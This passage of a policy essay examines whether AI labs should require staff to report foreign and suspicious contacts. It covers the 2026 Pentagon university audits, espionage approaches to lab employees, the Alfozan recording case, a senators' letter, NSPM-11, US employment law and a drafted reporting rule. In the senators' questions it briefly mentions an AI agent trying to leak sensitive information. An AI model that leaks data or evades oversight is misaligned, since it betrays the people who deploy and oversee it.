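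Supporters also argue that clear, uniform forms protect honest researchers. Slides from the law firm Feldesman Tucker Leifer Fidell (2023) quote the aims of the 2022 guidance, which include making compliance "straightforward and minimally burdensome" and not fueling "xenophobia or prejudice". Some critics of the investigations also favor clear rules. In 2024, NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American researchers. According to the journal article *Pandora's Box*, the head of the Asian American Scholar Forum responded that written, specific policies help reduce racial bias.

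The argument is plausible, but the main studies can't test it because Xie's survey ended in March 2022 and Jia's data ended in 2021, before the common form existed. Asking scientists the same questions again, particularly the one about mistakes on forms, would show whether clearer rules have made them less afraid.

### The 2026 university audits

For some Pentagon funding, disclosing a foreign partnership is no longer enough. Under NSPM-33, a researcher discloses a foreign tie and the funder decides whether it matters. But Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding university "fundamental research", meaning research intended for publication, in collaboration with any institution on a government list. The ban began in the defense act for fiscal 2025, and Congress extended it to fiscal 2026 money, as Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains.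 It also covers collaboration with anyone a listed institution employs, though officials can grant waivers.

The list is named after Section 1286 of the 2019 defense act. An update in July 2026 named 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran and added prominent civilian universities. A project could therefore have lost its funding in August because of a collaboration that was acceptable in June.

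On 17 August, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their ties to listed institutions and to "rebranded Confucius Institutes", successors to Chinese-backed language centers. Universities that didn't comply risked losing future research money. An unnamed official said Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30 (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*). A vice president of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She also feared that universities would be blamed for partnerships older than the list (CBS News, *Pentagon orders "research security audit" at University of Illinois, 29 other schools*, 2026).

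On 19 October, the department announced that the audits had produced more than 80 "termination-related actions" and that all 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) published the text of the announcement. Some of these actions were "precautionary terminations" of ties to organizations that aren't on the list, but the department didn't say how many. It also praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going "above and beyond".

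The total therefore doesn't show how much risk the audits removed. The announcement didn't claim that any of the 80 involved espionage, stolen data or even a false form. Some of the precautionary terminations may have ended useful, lawful research, which would be a chilling effect on entire universities. Praise for doing more than the minimum gives other universities a reason to do the same.

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 may add more rules. It had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

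### What private employers can learn

A private employer can use three lessons from this history, though it has a stronger reason than a university to ask about outside jobs. A company's most valuable work is secret, while most university research is meant for publication.

The first lesson is to define what employees must disclose. Kansas asked about "significant financial interests" and "time commitments in external professional activities". An honest professor with an unsigned offer might not know whether to disclose it. A company could ask instead: "Have you accepted, or are you discussing, any outside role, paid or unpaid, in any country?" The question doesn't need to single out China, because a second full-time job in Germany would have taken as much of Tao's time. Asking everyone the same question may also avoid some of the legal trouble that targeting one nationality could cause.

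Employees should also be able to correct their answers, because people forget things and a casual conversation can later become a job offer. The company could ask twice a year and protect employees who correct an answer late, as it would those who report an approach late. That protection wouldn't cover someone who invents a cover story, as Tao did. When the company finds an omission, it can apply the courts' test and ask which of its own decisions a complete answer would have changed. If it would have approved an undisclosed outside job anyway, a reminder is enough.

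Finally, a company shouldn't treat an omission as proof of espionage. The investigation of Tao began with accusations from someone who had demanded money from him, and the FBI found no spying. An employer that discovers a hidden job should ask the employee to explain it and, if necessary, limit his access in the meantime. The company needs separate evidence, such as records of the files he copied, to determine whether he took anything.

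## What do AI labs and governments now ask of AI lab staff?

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn their staff about spies, but press accounts of these warnings don't mention a duty to report being approached by one. The US government has ordered its agencies to offer willing AI companies help with security, which may include vetting. Two senators have also asked nine companies how they vet and monitor their employees. Neither step requires employees to report anything, so for most lab staff, a duty to report would have to come from their employer.

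### What the labs tell their staff

Most of the published detail concerns OpenAI. People familiar with its training, quoted in Mint, say that besides the playground scenario it covers strangers who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or try to seduce employees. Trainers tell a story in which a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a redhead, then a young man.

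OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transit, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited someone on the cleaning or kitchen staff. These precautions work even if nobody reports anything. But an employee who uses the training on seduction and friendly strangers to recognize an approach protects only herself unless she reports it.

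The table separates what is known about each company from what isn't.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns staff about spies | Yes, according to people familiar with the training | Yes, according to the press, with few details | Yes, according to the press, with few details |
| Has people who could handle a report | Yes, according to a spokesperson | Yes, judging by its counterintelligence hiring | Yes, according to press accounts of one report |
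| Has a written duty to report approaches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Any of the three companies may well have a written rule that staff must report these contacts. Companies often keep their staff handbooks and security policies private, and a journalist describing a training session might report the vivid details and leave out a routine instruction to contact the security team. The press accounts don't mention such a rule, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

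### The Google engineer who reported a stranger

The best public example of a report by AI lab staff comes from a *New York Times* investigation, which Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* summarized in Italian. In early 2026, a woman started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She said she came from a town near his California hometown and that she loved climbing, as he did. He turned down her invitation to dinner. The next day he met her again near his hotel.

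The coincidences made him suspicious, and he told Google's security team. The team later told him that she was very probably a spy.

The summary doesn't name the engineer. Google drew the conclusion about the woman, and the evidence for it isn't public. Two strangers can share a hobby and a home region, and people who use the same gym may well be staying in the same neighborhood.

Still, the story fits a known method. Mark Trott, who spent more than a decade in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office, says spies study their targets' social media and sometimes hire private detectives to learn their routines, so they can arrange to run into them. *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, an article in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, quoted his remarks from the *San Francisco Standard*. A hometown and a love of climbing are the kind of details many people post online.

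The summary doesn't mention anyone asking the engineer about his work. If Google had told employees to report only people who asked for confidential information, he would have had nothing to report yet. He noticed that a stranger knew the right things to say and then turned up twice. A company's instructions could describe this as something employees can check, such as "Someone you don't know keeps appearing in places you go." He also heard back from the security team, which many people who report never do.

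A member of Google's security team told the *Times* that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses romance or sex to get information, had nearly doubled in a year, and that many involved AI staff. Without the underlying numbers, we can't tell whether cases rose from about five to ten or from about 100 to 200. Google has also been warning its employees, so some of the increase may come from people reporting encounters they would once have ignored.

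Some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. That would penalize employees for being single, and it wouldn't have helped here, because the woman approached the engineer in New York.

There may be many similar cases that nobody outside the companies hears about. Holden Triplett, who once led the FBI's offices in Russia and China, told the *Standard* that spies usually aren't caught, and that companies don't publicize it when they are. He co-founded a security consultancy, so he benefits if clients believe this, but companies do have reason to keep such incidents quiet.

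### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who has a US green card. Employees had found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that OpenAI examined the device, identified the employee it thought was responsible and referred the matter to the FBI. OpenAI then fired him.

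Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. They haven't charged him with acting as a foreign agent. In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. But engineers need trade secrets to do their jobs, so having such material doesn't prove he stole it.

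The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond that month. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, including his communications with government officials. A hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The word "spy" in that headline goes further than the charge. His trial is set for 20 January, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

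Prosecutors, arguing that Alfozan might flee, said that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). The claim has not been tested at trial. Even if it is true, discussing a job in one's home country is legal, and he may not have found the offer suspicious. A rule requiring employees to disclose outside jobs they are discussing would have covered it, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI had one.

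### Nine questions from two senators

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators were worried about Chinese espionage, through employees' access as well as hacking. They cited the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

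The full letter is in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). Among other things, the senators asked each company:

- how it vets employees, detects insider threats and monitors people with privileged access,
- how many people have access to model weights,
- how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them have access to weights, and which jobs it doesn't let them hold,
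- whether it would notify the government if a foreign-linked actor took sensitive information, or if one of its own AI agents tried to leak it.

None of the nine questions covers whether employees must report an approach. The question about notifying the government comes closest, but it is about cases where a company suspects someone has already accessed, copied or taken information. Suppose a former classmate offers a researcher money for a list of the training methods her lab has abandoned, and she refuses and tells nobody. Her lab could answer all nine questions fully and honestly without knowing about the offer.

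The senators asked for answers by 26 May. The companies' replies, if they sent any, don't appear to be public. A company could have described its reporting rules when answering the question about insider threats, so the replies might contain details missing from the press accounts.

The questions about Chinese nationals reflect a wider concern in Washington, where several Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability, according to Mint. The senators cited an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy and that the Chinese Communist Party intimidates people abroad who work on frontier AI. This is a reason to worry about pressure on these employees, but a headcount doesn't show whether anyone has pressured them, and they may be the only ones who can tell their employer.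 A headcount of Chinese nationals also misses people spying for others. According to Key4biz, the *Times* found that Russia, the Gulf states and rival companies spy on American technology firms too.

### NSPM-11 and help with vetting

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The text, published as the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), lists what the partnerships may include:

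- sharing intelligence about threats,
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems,
- help with personnel vetting,
- security research that companies can't do alone,
- better physical and cyber security for data centers,
- technical support like that which defense companies receive.

The deadline was in early October. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce the partnerships, so an employee may not know whether her company has one.

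The memorandum also doesn't define "personnel vetting". An agency might only advise a lab on how to run background checks, or it might compare applicants' names with intelligence records, which would affect applicants far more. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government, so someone who lost a job offer because of a mistaken match couldn't rely on it to challenge the decision.

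Vetting and contact reporting also cover different periods. A background check examines a person's past, usually before she starts work, so it can't detect a consultant who first writes to her two years later. NSPM-11 offers AI companies technical support like that given to cleared defense contractors, but doesn't require them to report suspicious contacts as those contractors must.

Threat intelligence may be the more useful offer for employees, because a lab that knows which fake consulting firms are active can name them in warnings to staff. Agencies could also tell labs what happened to the reports the labs passed on, which would partly address the complaint, reported by DiMolfetta, that help is one-sided.

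The administration has closed the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a Biden-era group that prosecuted technology theft and export violations. The group had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Key4biz reports that the White House responded to criticism by pointing to a 42% rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025.

### When the law already applies

Some lab employees have a legal duty to report approaches, mainly because they hold a security clearance. The table lists four common situations in the United States.

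| The employee's situation | What applies | Must she report a stranger's approach? |
|---|---|---|
| She holds a clearance | SEAD 3 and, if she works for a cleared contractor, the NISPOM rule | Yes, if he tries to elicit protected information or she suspects a foreign intelligence service |
| Her lab has a classified contract, but she has no clearance | The NISPOM rule, which binds the company | Not under that rule, though the company must report possible espionage at its sites |
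| She works with export-controlled technology | Export rules and her company's control plan | Not normally |
| None of these | Company policy and her contract | Only if her employer requires it |

More lab staff may come to need clearances, which would move them into the first row of the table. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. A researcher who needed a clearance to join the reserve would have to follow SEAD 3, including its rules on foreign friends and travel, even if her employer had no such rules.

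Export controls restrict who gets access to technology. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco can count as exporting it to that person's country. A company may need a license first, and it may write a technology control plan for who can see it. An employee might have to report that a colleague opened a restricted file, but such plans don't normally cover a conversation with a stranger at a gym.

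The government can also restrict access by nationality at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours and restored access gradually after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* explains that the order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. It is unclear whether the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If it did, they may have lost access to models they had helped build, but an access limit alone wouldn't have required them to report their contacts.

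No general US federal law appears to require uncleared employees of private companies to report a foreign contact or a suspicious approach. British and Australian agencies encourage private employees to report approaches but don't appear to require uncleared lab staff to do so. An employer can create a duty to report in a contract or staff policy, and an employee who ignored it would normally risk discipline or dismissal, not prosecution.

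## Should AI labs require staff to report foreign and suspicious contacts?

AI labs probably should require all staff to report suspicious approaches. They should ask only staff with access to the most valuable secrets about foreign relationships, and only about a few defined kinds. A lab that applied SEAD 3 to everyone would collect thousands of reports about relatives and friends, but it would lack the government's investigators and hearings to judge them fairly. US employment law also limits what a lab can ask and what it can do with the answers.

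### Four policies

| Policy | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Approaches that alarm an employee | Approaches that seem trivial or embarrassing | Very little |
| Suspicious-approach duty for all staff | Odd requests from anyone, including Americans | Approaches nobody finds odd; employees who have agreed to cooperate | False alarms; possible misuse against whistleblowers |
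| The same duty, plus a narrow foreign-contact duty for people with critical access | Also second jobs and close ties to foreign officials, before anyone asks for anything | Similar ties among other staff; people who lie | Less privacy for a small group |
| SEAD 3 for everyone | Also most close foreign friends and relatives, and foreign travel | Friendly Americans who work for a foreign service; people who lie | Less privacy for everyone, above all foreign-born staff |

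A duty to report adds little when an employee is already alarmed. The Google engineer who reported the woman he had met twice in New York might well have done so without a rule. The duty matters more for someone who finds a message slightly odd and is about to delete it.

Neither policy would have done much about Linwei Ding's secret work for two Chinese companies. The narrow foreign-contact duty could have required him to report it, but only if his role was on the lab's list of roles subject to the duty.

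Deciding who belongs on that list is hard. A lab might start with the people who can copy model weights, but employees can also leak a model's architecture, meaning its basic design. RAND (2024), which set out five levels of security for weights, focused on them partly because they are easier to protect than the architecture. The architecture takes up far less space, more people have to know it, and it can leave the company "in the mind of an engineer".

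Training methods are much the same. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the five levels to this kind of know-how. From their experts' comments, they drew the example of a 30-minute call, about the length of a paid consulting call, as a way someone could pass on an insight. They also counted knowledge of what *doesn't* work as part of an insight's value. The list should therefore include some researchers who never work with the weights, and many people left off it will still know things worth paying for.

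### What security specialists have proposed

The published proposals mostly reserve contact reporting for people with sensitive access. The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues places it at the fourth of five levels, a level meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state agencies. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would have to disclose "all relationships that could present conflicts or coercion risks". This covers an American brother-in-law at a rival lab as well as a cousin in a foreign ministry. But an employee could read it as covering anyone she loves, since someone could threaten them to coerce her.

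The framework describes what each level of protection would require, without recommending that labs adopt it. Its 20 workshop participants ranked human spying as the top threat. They disagreed over whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity and company culture.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the third policy. It is a draft from a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft divides jobs into five tiers by access. Employees in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth and fifth tiers must also give notice of travel.

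However, staff in every tier have to complete a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire. If a lab's version also asked about close foreign contacts, a receptionist would have to list her close foreign friends when she was hired, even though no rule required her to report new ones later. The draft dates from March 2026, and its authors expect to revise it substantially. They thank security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing, but say this doesn't imply endorsement.

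Neither document lists a duty for ordinary staff to report a stranger's approach, although the task force keeps its detailed rules in a separate framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' second level does include security training for researchers and protection for people who report security concerns.

Experts seem to consider vetting useful but not urgent. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*. Adapting government background checks to AI labs came tenth for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten for importance. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance. (Several of the authors work for a company that sells security services to labs, which they disclose.)

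*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, argues against both ignoring the risk and barring foreign staff. Under its proposal, most employees would need only checks of their immigration status and government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would get a deeper review of their contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face something close to a clearance investigation.

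The article doesn't propose a duty to report contacts, but the deeper review would need similar information. It borrows from an arms export rule under which employers look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. An engineer from one of those countries would have much more to explain than one from the United States.

### The case for a duty

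The harm from a theft could reach far beyond the lab, which is a good reason not to leave reporting to each employee's discretion. Two senators wrote in the letter published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks that stealing weights is less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing "a finished AI product". A lab that loses a model bears only part of the harm, so it may invest less in prevention than the public would want. Gekker and colleagues use this argument to justify government funding for expensive security measures, but it also applies to cheap ones such as a reporting rule.

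A duty would also make it easier to link separate approaches. Suppose a fake consulting firm writes to six researchers, who decide independently whether to report it. The security team needs at least two reports to see a pattern. If each researcher has a 20% chance of reporting, the team gets two or more reports 34% of the time. At 50%, it does so 89% of the time. A moderate rise in reporting can therefore make a large difference to what the team can work out. (The percentages are invented, and no study shows how much a duty would raise reporting at a lab.)

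Reporting a flattering message from a stranger is probably less embarrassing when everyone has to do it. A reporting requirement also gives employees a polite way to end the conversation, because they can say they have to report such requests.

A rule based on a contact's behavior could also help foreign-born staff, because it leaves less room for prejudice. An American consultant and a Chinese one who asked the same question would be treated the same.

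### The case against a duty

The main objection to requiring staff to report foreign contacts is that labs depend heavily on the people who would have the most to report. Citing research by others, Just Security reports that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also reports that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences had studied in China as undergraduates, and that China is recruiting researchers aggressively. If the requirement drove away even a few of these researchers, a lab could lose more know-how than it protected.

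These employees have also recently seen how quickly nationality can affect their work. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company's foreign staff lost access to them until the end of the month, according to Just Security. After that, a form asking about parents abroad may look like preparation for the next restriction. US scientists with Chinese collaborators cut back lawful work after 2018 even though very few were under investigation. However, they faced a threat of federal prosecution, which a company policy doesn't carry.

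The forms would reveal a great deal about employees' private lives to their employer. A list of friendships can show that someone is gay, belongs to a religious minority or supports an opposition party in her home country. A foreign intelligence service could also use such a list to find people to pressure. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen its background investigation records on 21.5 million people, and a lab may not protect its files any better.

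The duty to report suspicious approaches is far less intrusive, but it is easier to abuse in one respect. Journalists, rival recruiters and government investigators all ask for non-public information, or can seem to. If employees have to report every request, managers could learn who is thinking of leaving and who has been talking to a regulator. Even if a lab never used the reports this way, the rule could still discourage staff from making those contacts. A lab has to write exemptions into the rule, because a manager's promise not to misuse the reports may not be kept after that manager leaves.

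### What the clearance system has and a lab doesn't

In the clearance system, an employer reports a concern and the government evaluates it. RAND's guide to federal vetting treats the background investigation and the clearance decision as separate steps. At a lab, the same few people might receive the report, investigate it and decide whether the employee keeps her access.

A contractor's employee who is about to lose her clearance normally gets written reasons, a chance to respond, a hearing and an appeal. These protections can come too late, as they did in *Becker v. Philco*, but most private employees have nothing like them, because American employers can generally fire people without giving a reason. A lab could offer a modest version of these protections by having someone outside the security team review any lasting loss of access.

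Labs also know less than governments about who is behind an approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A security officer at a lab can find out whether a consulting firm is registered, but probably not whether a foreign intelligence service pays it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need the government's help.

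Finally, a lab that volunteers a report has weaker protection than a contractor if the report turns out to be unfair. The absolute immunity in *Becker* covers reports that the government requires from contractors. A lab that volunteers a report would mostly have to rely on ordinary state law. California protects employers who share information in good faith with people who have a legitimate interest in it, but not those who act with malice. Since 2021 it has also denied absolute privilege to people who knowingly or recklessly make false crime reports to the police. A lab's lawyers may therefore be cautious about calling the FBI, but this is arguably a better balance than the contractor rule for an employee facing a false accusation.

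### What US law allows

No single law prohibits labs from requiring contact reports, but several limit which staff a lab can require to report, what it can require them to report and how it can treat them afterwards. The table covers the main federal laws and those of California, where most frontier labs are based.

| Subject | Federal law | California law | What it means for a reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
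| National origin | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination in hiring, firing and working conditions | Also protects people who associate with members of a national group | Ask everyone in the same role the same questions |
| Citizenship status | Immigration law bars hiring or firing citizens, refugees and many green-card holders because of their status | Bars discrimination over immigration status unless federal immigration law requires it | Don't write separate rules for visa holders |
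| Off-duty conduct | Little general protection in private companies | The constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers | Ask only what a person's access justifies |
| Collective activity | Most non-managers may act together over pay and conditions | Employees may disclose their pay and working conditions | Exempt unions, and talk about working conditions |
| Whistleblowing | Protects confidential disclosures of trade secrets to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime | Protects reports of suspected violations to public agencies | Never require notice of these contacts |

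Title VII has an exception for jobs that are subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order. A cleared contractor can rely on it when an employee fails to meet such a requirement, but a lab that copies SEAD 3 into its staff handbook can't, because the lab's requirement comes from company policy.

A rule that never mentions nationality can still cause legal trouble if it affects one national group much more than others. The lab would then have to show that the rule was related to the job and necessary for the business. It could probably do so for engineers who can copy model weights, but would find it hard to do so for catering staff. California's protection for association makes the problem worse, because a foreign-contact rule requires employees to report whom they associate with. A lab that reassigned an American employee because her boyfriend was Iranian might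 have to defend the decision in court.

California's Labor Code also has a provision on lawful conduct outside working hours. Judges have read it narrowly, as protecting only rights that exist elsewhere in the law, so employees would probably do better to rely on the constitutional right to privacy. In privacy cases, courts weigh how serious the intrusion is against the employer's reason for it, and a less intrusive alternative counts against the employer. A duty to report suspicious approaches is less intrusive than SEAD 3's reporting rules, so it would be an argument against applying those rules to all staff.

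Checking a report can create legal duties too. If a lab hires an outside investigator to look into someone's character or way of life, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act generally requires the lab to tell that person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the investigator's report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see such an assessment. Just Security suggests letting the government hold the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or having Congress override California's procedures for a few defined AI jobs. Either change would help the lab, but an employee could then lose access because of information they aren't allowed to see.

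Whistleblower rules have become stricter for AI developers in particular. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who work on managing critical safety risks if they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. That channel would be of little use if another policy required the same employee to report every call from a state official.

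### How many reports would each policy produce?

If a lab had 4,000 employees, including 1,600 foreign nationals with ten continuing foreign ties each, those ties alone would produce 16,000 initial reports under SEAD 3. If strangers approached 2% of its staff suspiciously each year, and each of those employees reported it once, the lab would receive 80 reports of suspicious approaches a year.

To estimate the workload, suppose also that:

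- the other 2,400 employees have two continuing foreign ties each, which adds 4,800 reports,
- staff report four harmless contacts for every suspicious one, which brings those reports to 400,
- 200 people have critical access, and half of them have one relationship to report under the narrow duty,
- the security team spends half an hour on an ordinary foreign tie, an hour on an approach and two hours on a relationship under the narrow duty.

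| Policy | Reports in the first year | Hours for the security team |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-approach duty | 400 | 400 |
| The same, plus the narrow duty | 500 | 600 |
| SEAD 3 for everyone | 21,200 | 10,800 |

Voluntary reporting would produce fewer than 400 reports. At 1,800 working hours a year, the combined duty would take a third of one person's time, and SEAD 3 would take six people working full-time. The SEAD 3 figure excludes foreign travel and the time employees spend filling in forms.

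These results depend on guesses, but foreign ties would outnumber suspicious approaches even if those guesses were far off. Nobody has published the rate of approaches to AI lab staff. If it were 10% a year instead of 2%, there would be 400 suspicious approaches, still far fewer than the 16,000 foreign ties. At 2%, the two would be equal only if there were one foreign tie for every 20 foreign nationals. The gap would narrow after the first year, because employees would report only new ties and significant changes. If those came to a tenth of the total, the lab would get about 2,080 foreign-contact reports a year.

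A lab that spends billions of dollars on computing could easily afford six more security staff, so the workload alone isn't a strong argument against SEAD 3. The bigger problem is how often reviewers would flag harmless ties. If one in 1,000 of the 20,800 ties is dangerous, there are about 21 dangerous ties. If reviewers catch four-fifths of those, or 17, and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones, or about 1,040, only one flagged tie in 62 would be dangerous. Foreign nationals account for 77% of the ties, so about 800 of the false alarms would concern their families and friends.

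### A model rule

A lab could cover both duties in a rule a few short paragraphs long. This draft assumes the lab already has a quick reporting channel and has promised in writing not to punish honest mistakes.

> 1. Everyone must tell the security team if a person of any nationality asks for our non-public technical or security information and has no business reason to have it, or uses money, favors or threats to get it. You must also report any offer of paid work closely related to your job if you ask who the client is and aren't told.
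> 2. If your role is on the critical-access list, also tell the team about any second job, paid or unpaid, and any close relationship with someone you know works for a foreign government, military or intelligence service.
> 3. You don't have to report other friends or relatives, a job search, union activity, conversations about working conditions, or contact with a journalist, lawyer, lawmaker or public agency. This paragraph overrides the first two, except that you must report a supposed journalist who offers to pay for secrets.
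> 4. Only the security team and its lawyer will see your report, unless they have to involve the authorities. If we limit your access for more than two weeks because of it, we will give you written reasons and someone outside the team will review the decision. We will delete reports of harmless contacts after a year.

If a recruiter from a rival lab asks a researcher whether she would like to work on training large models, she doesn't have to report it. But if a consultancy then offers her $500 for a call about training methods and won't name its client, she has to report the offer before she takes the call.

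The harder case is a genuine job interview in which a rival's engineer asks an employee which of her lab's experiments failed. She doesn't have to report her job search, but she does have to report the question, and she can hardly do that without revealing the interview. The security team's promise not to tell her manager helps. The lab could also let her report through an outside lawyer, who would pass on only the question and the company's name. Some employees will still not report such questions, and the lab should accept that rather than monitor who is looking for a job.

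**A relative abroad who asks about work.** A researcher's uncle in Shenzhen asks her on a family call whether her lab's next model is coming out soon. He is probably just curious, and a release date isn't technical information, so she doesn't have to report the question. A month later he asks which of two ways of filtering training data the lab chose, because "a friend at the institute" wants to know. She has to report that question, and would have to even if he lived in the United States.

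Her uncle may be under pressure himself, and she may fear that a report will endanger him or jeopardize her visa. The security team should talk to her before it contacts anyone outside the company, and it shouldn't restrict her access just because he asked about the data. If her role is on the critical-access list, and she is close to her uncle and he works for a Chinese ministry, she should already have reported the relationship. If he sells furniture, she doesn't have to report him until he asks about the data.

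If a reporter calls an engineer to ask whether the lab cut short its safety tests before a launch, the engineer doesn't have to report the call, whether or not she answers the question. She must still protect trade secrets, exempt or not, and the law protects her far better if she takes evidence of wrongdoing to a public agency than if she gives it to a newspaper.

If the caller offers $2,000 for the test results, she has to report him. The draft limits this exception to journalists because some public agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, legally pay rewards to whistleblowers.

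A spy could pose as a reporter, offer nothing and ask an engineer technical questions for weeks. The rule would miss him unless the engineer became suspicious and chose to tell someone. She could protect herself by calling the newspaper's main number to check whether he works there. A lab could close this gap only by requiring staff to report every call from the press, and it would then have a list of the employees whom journalists had contacted.
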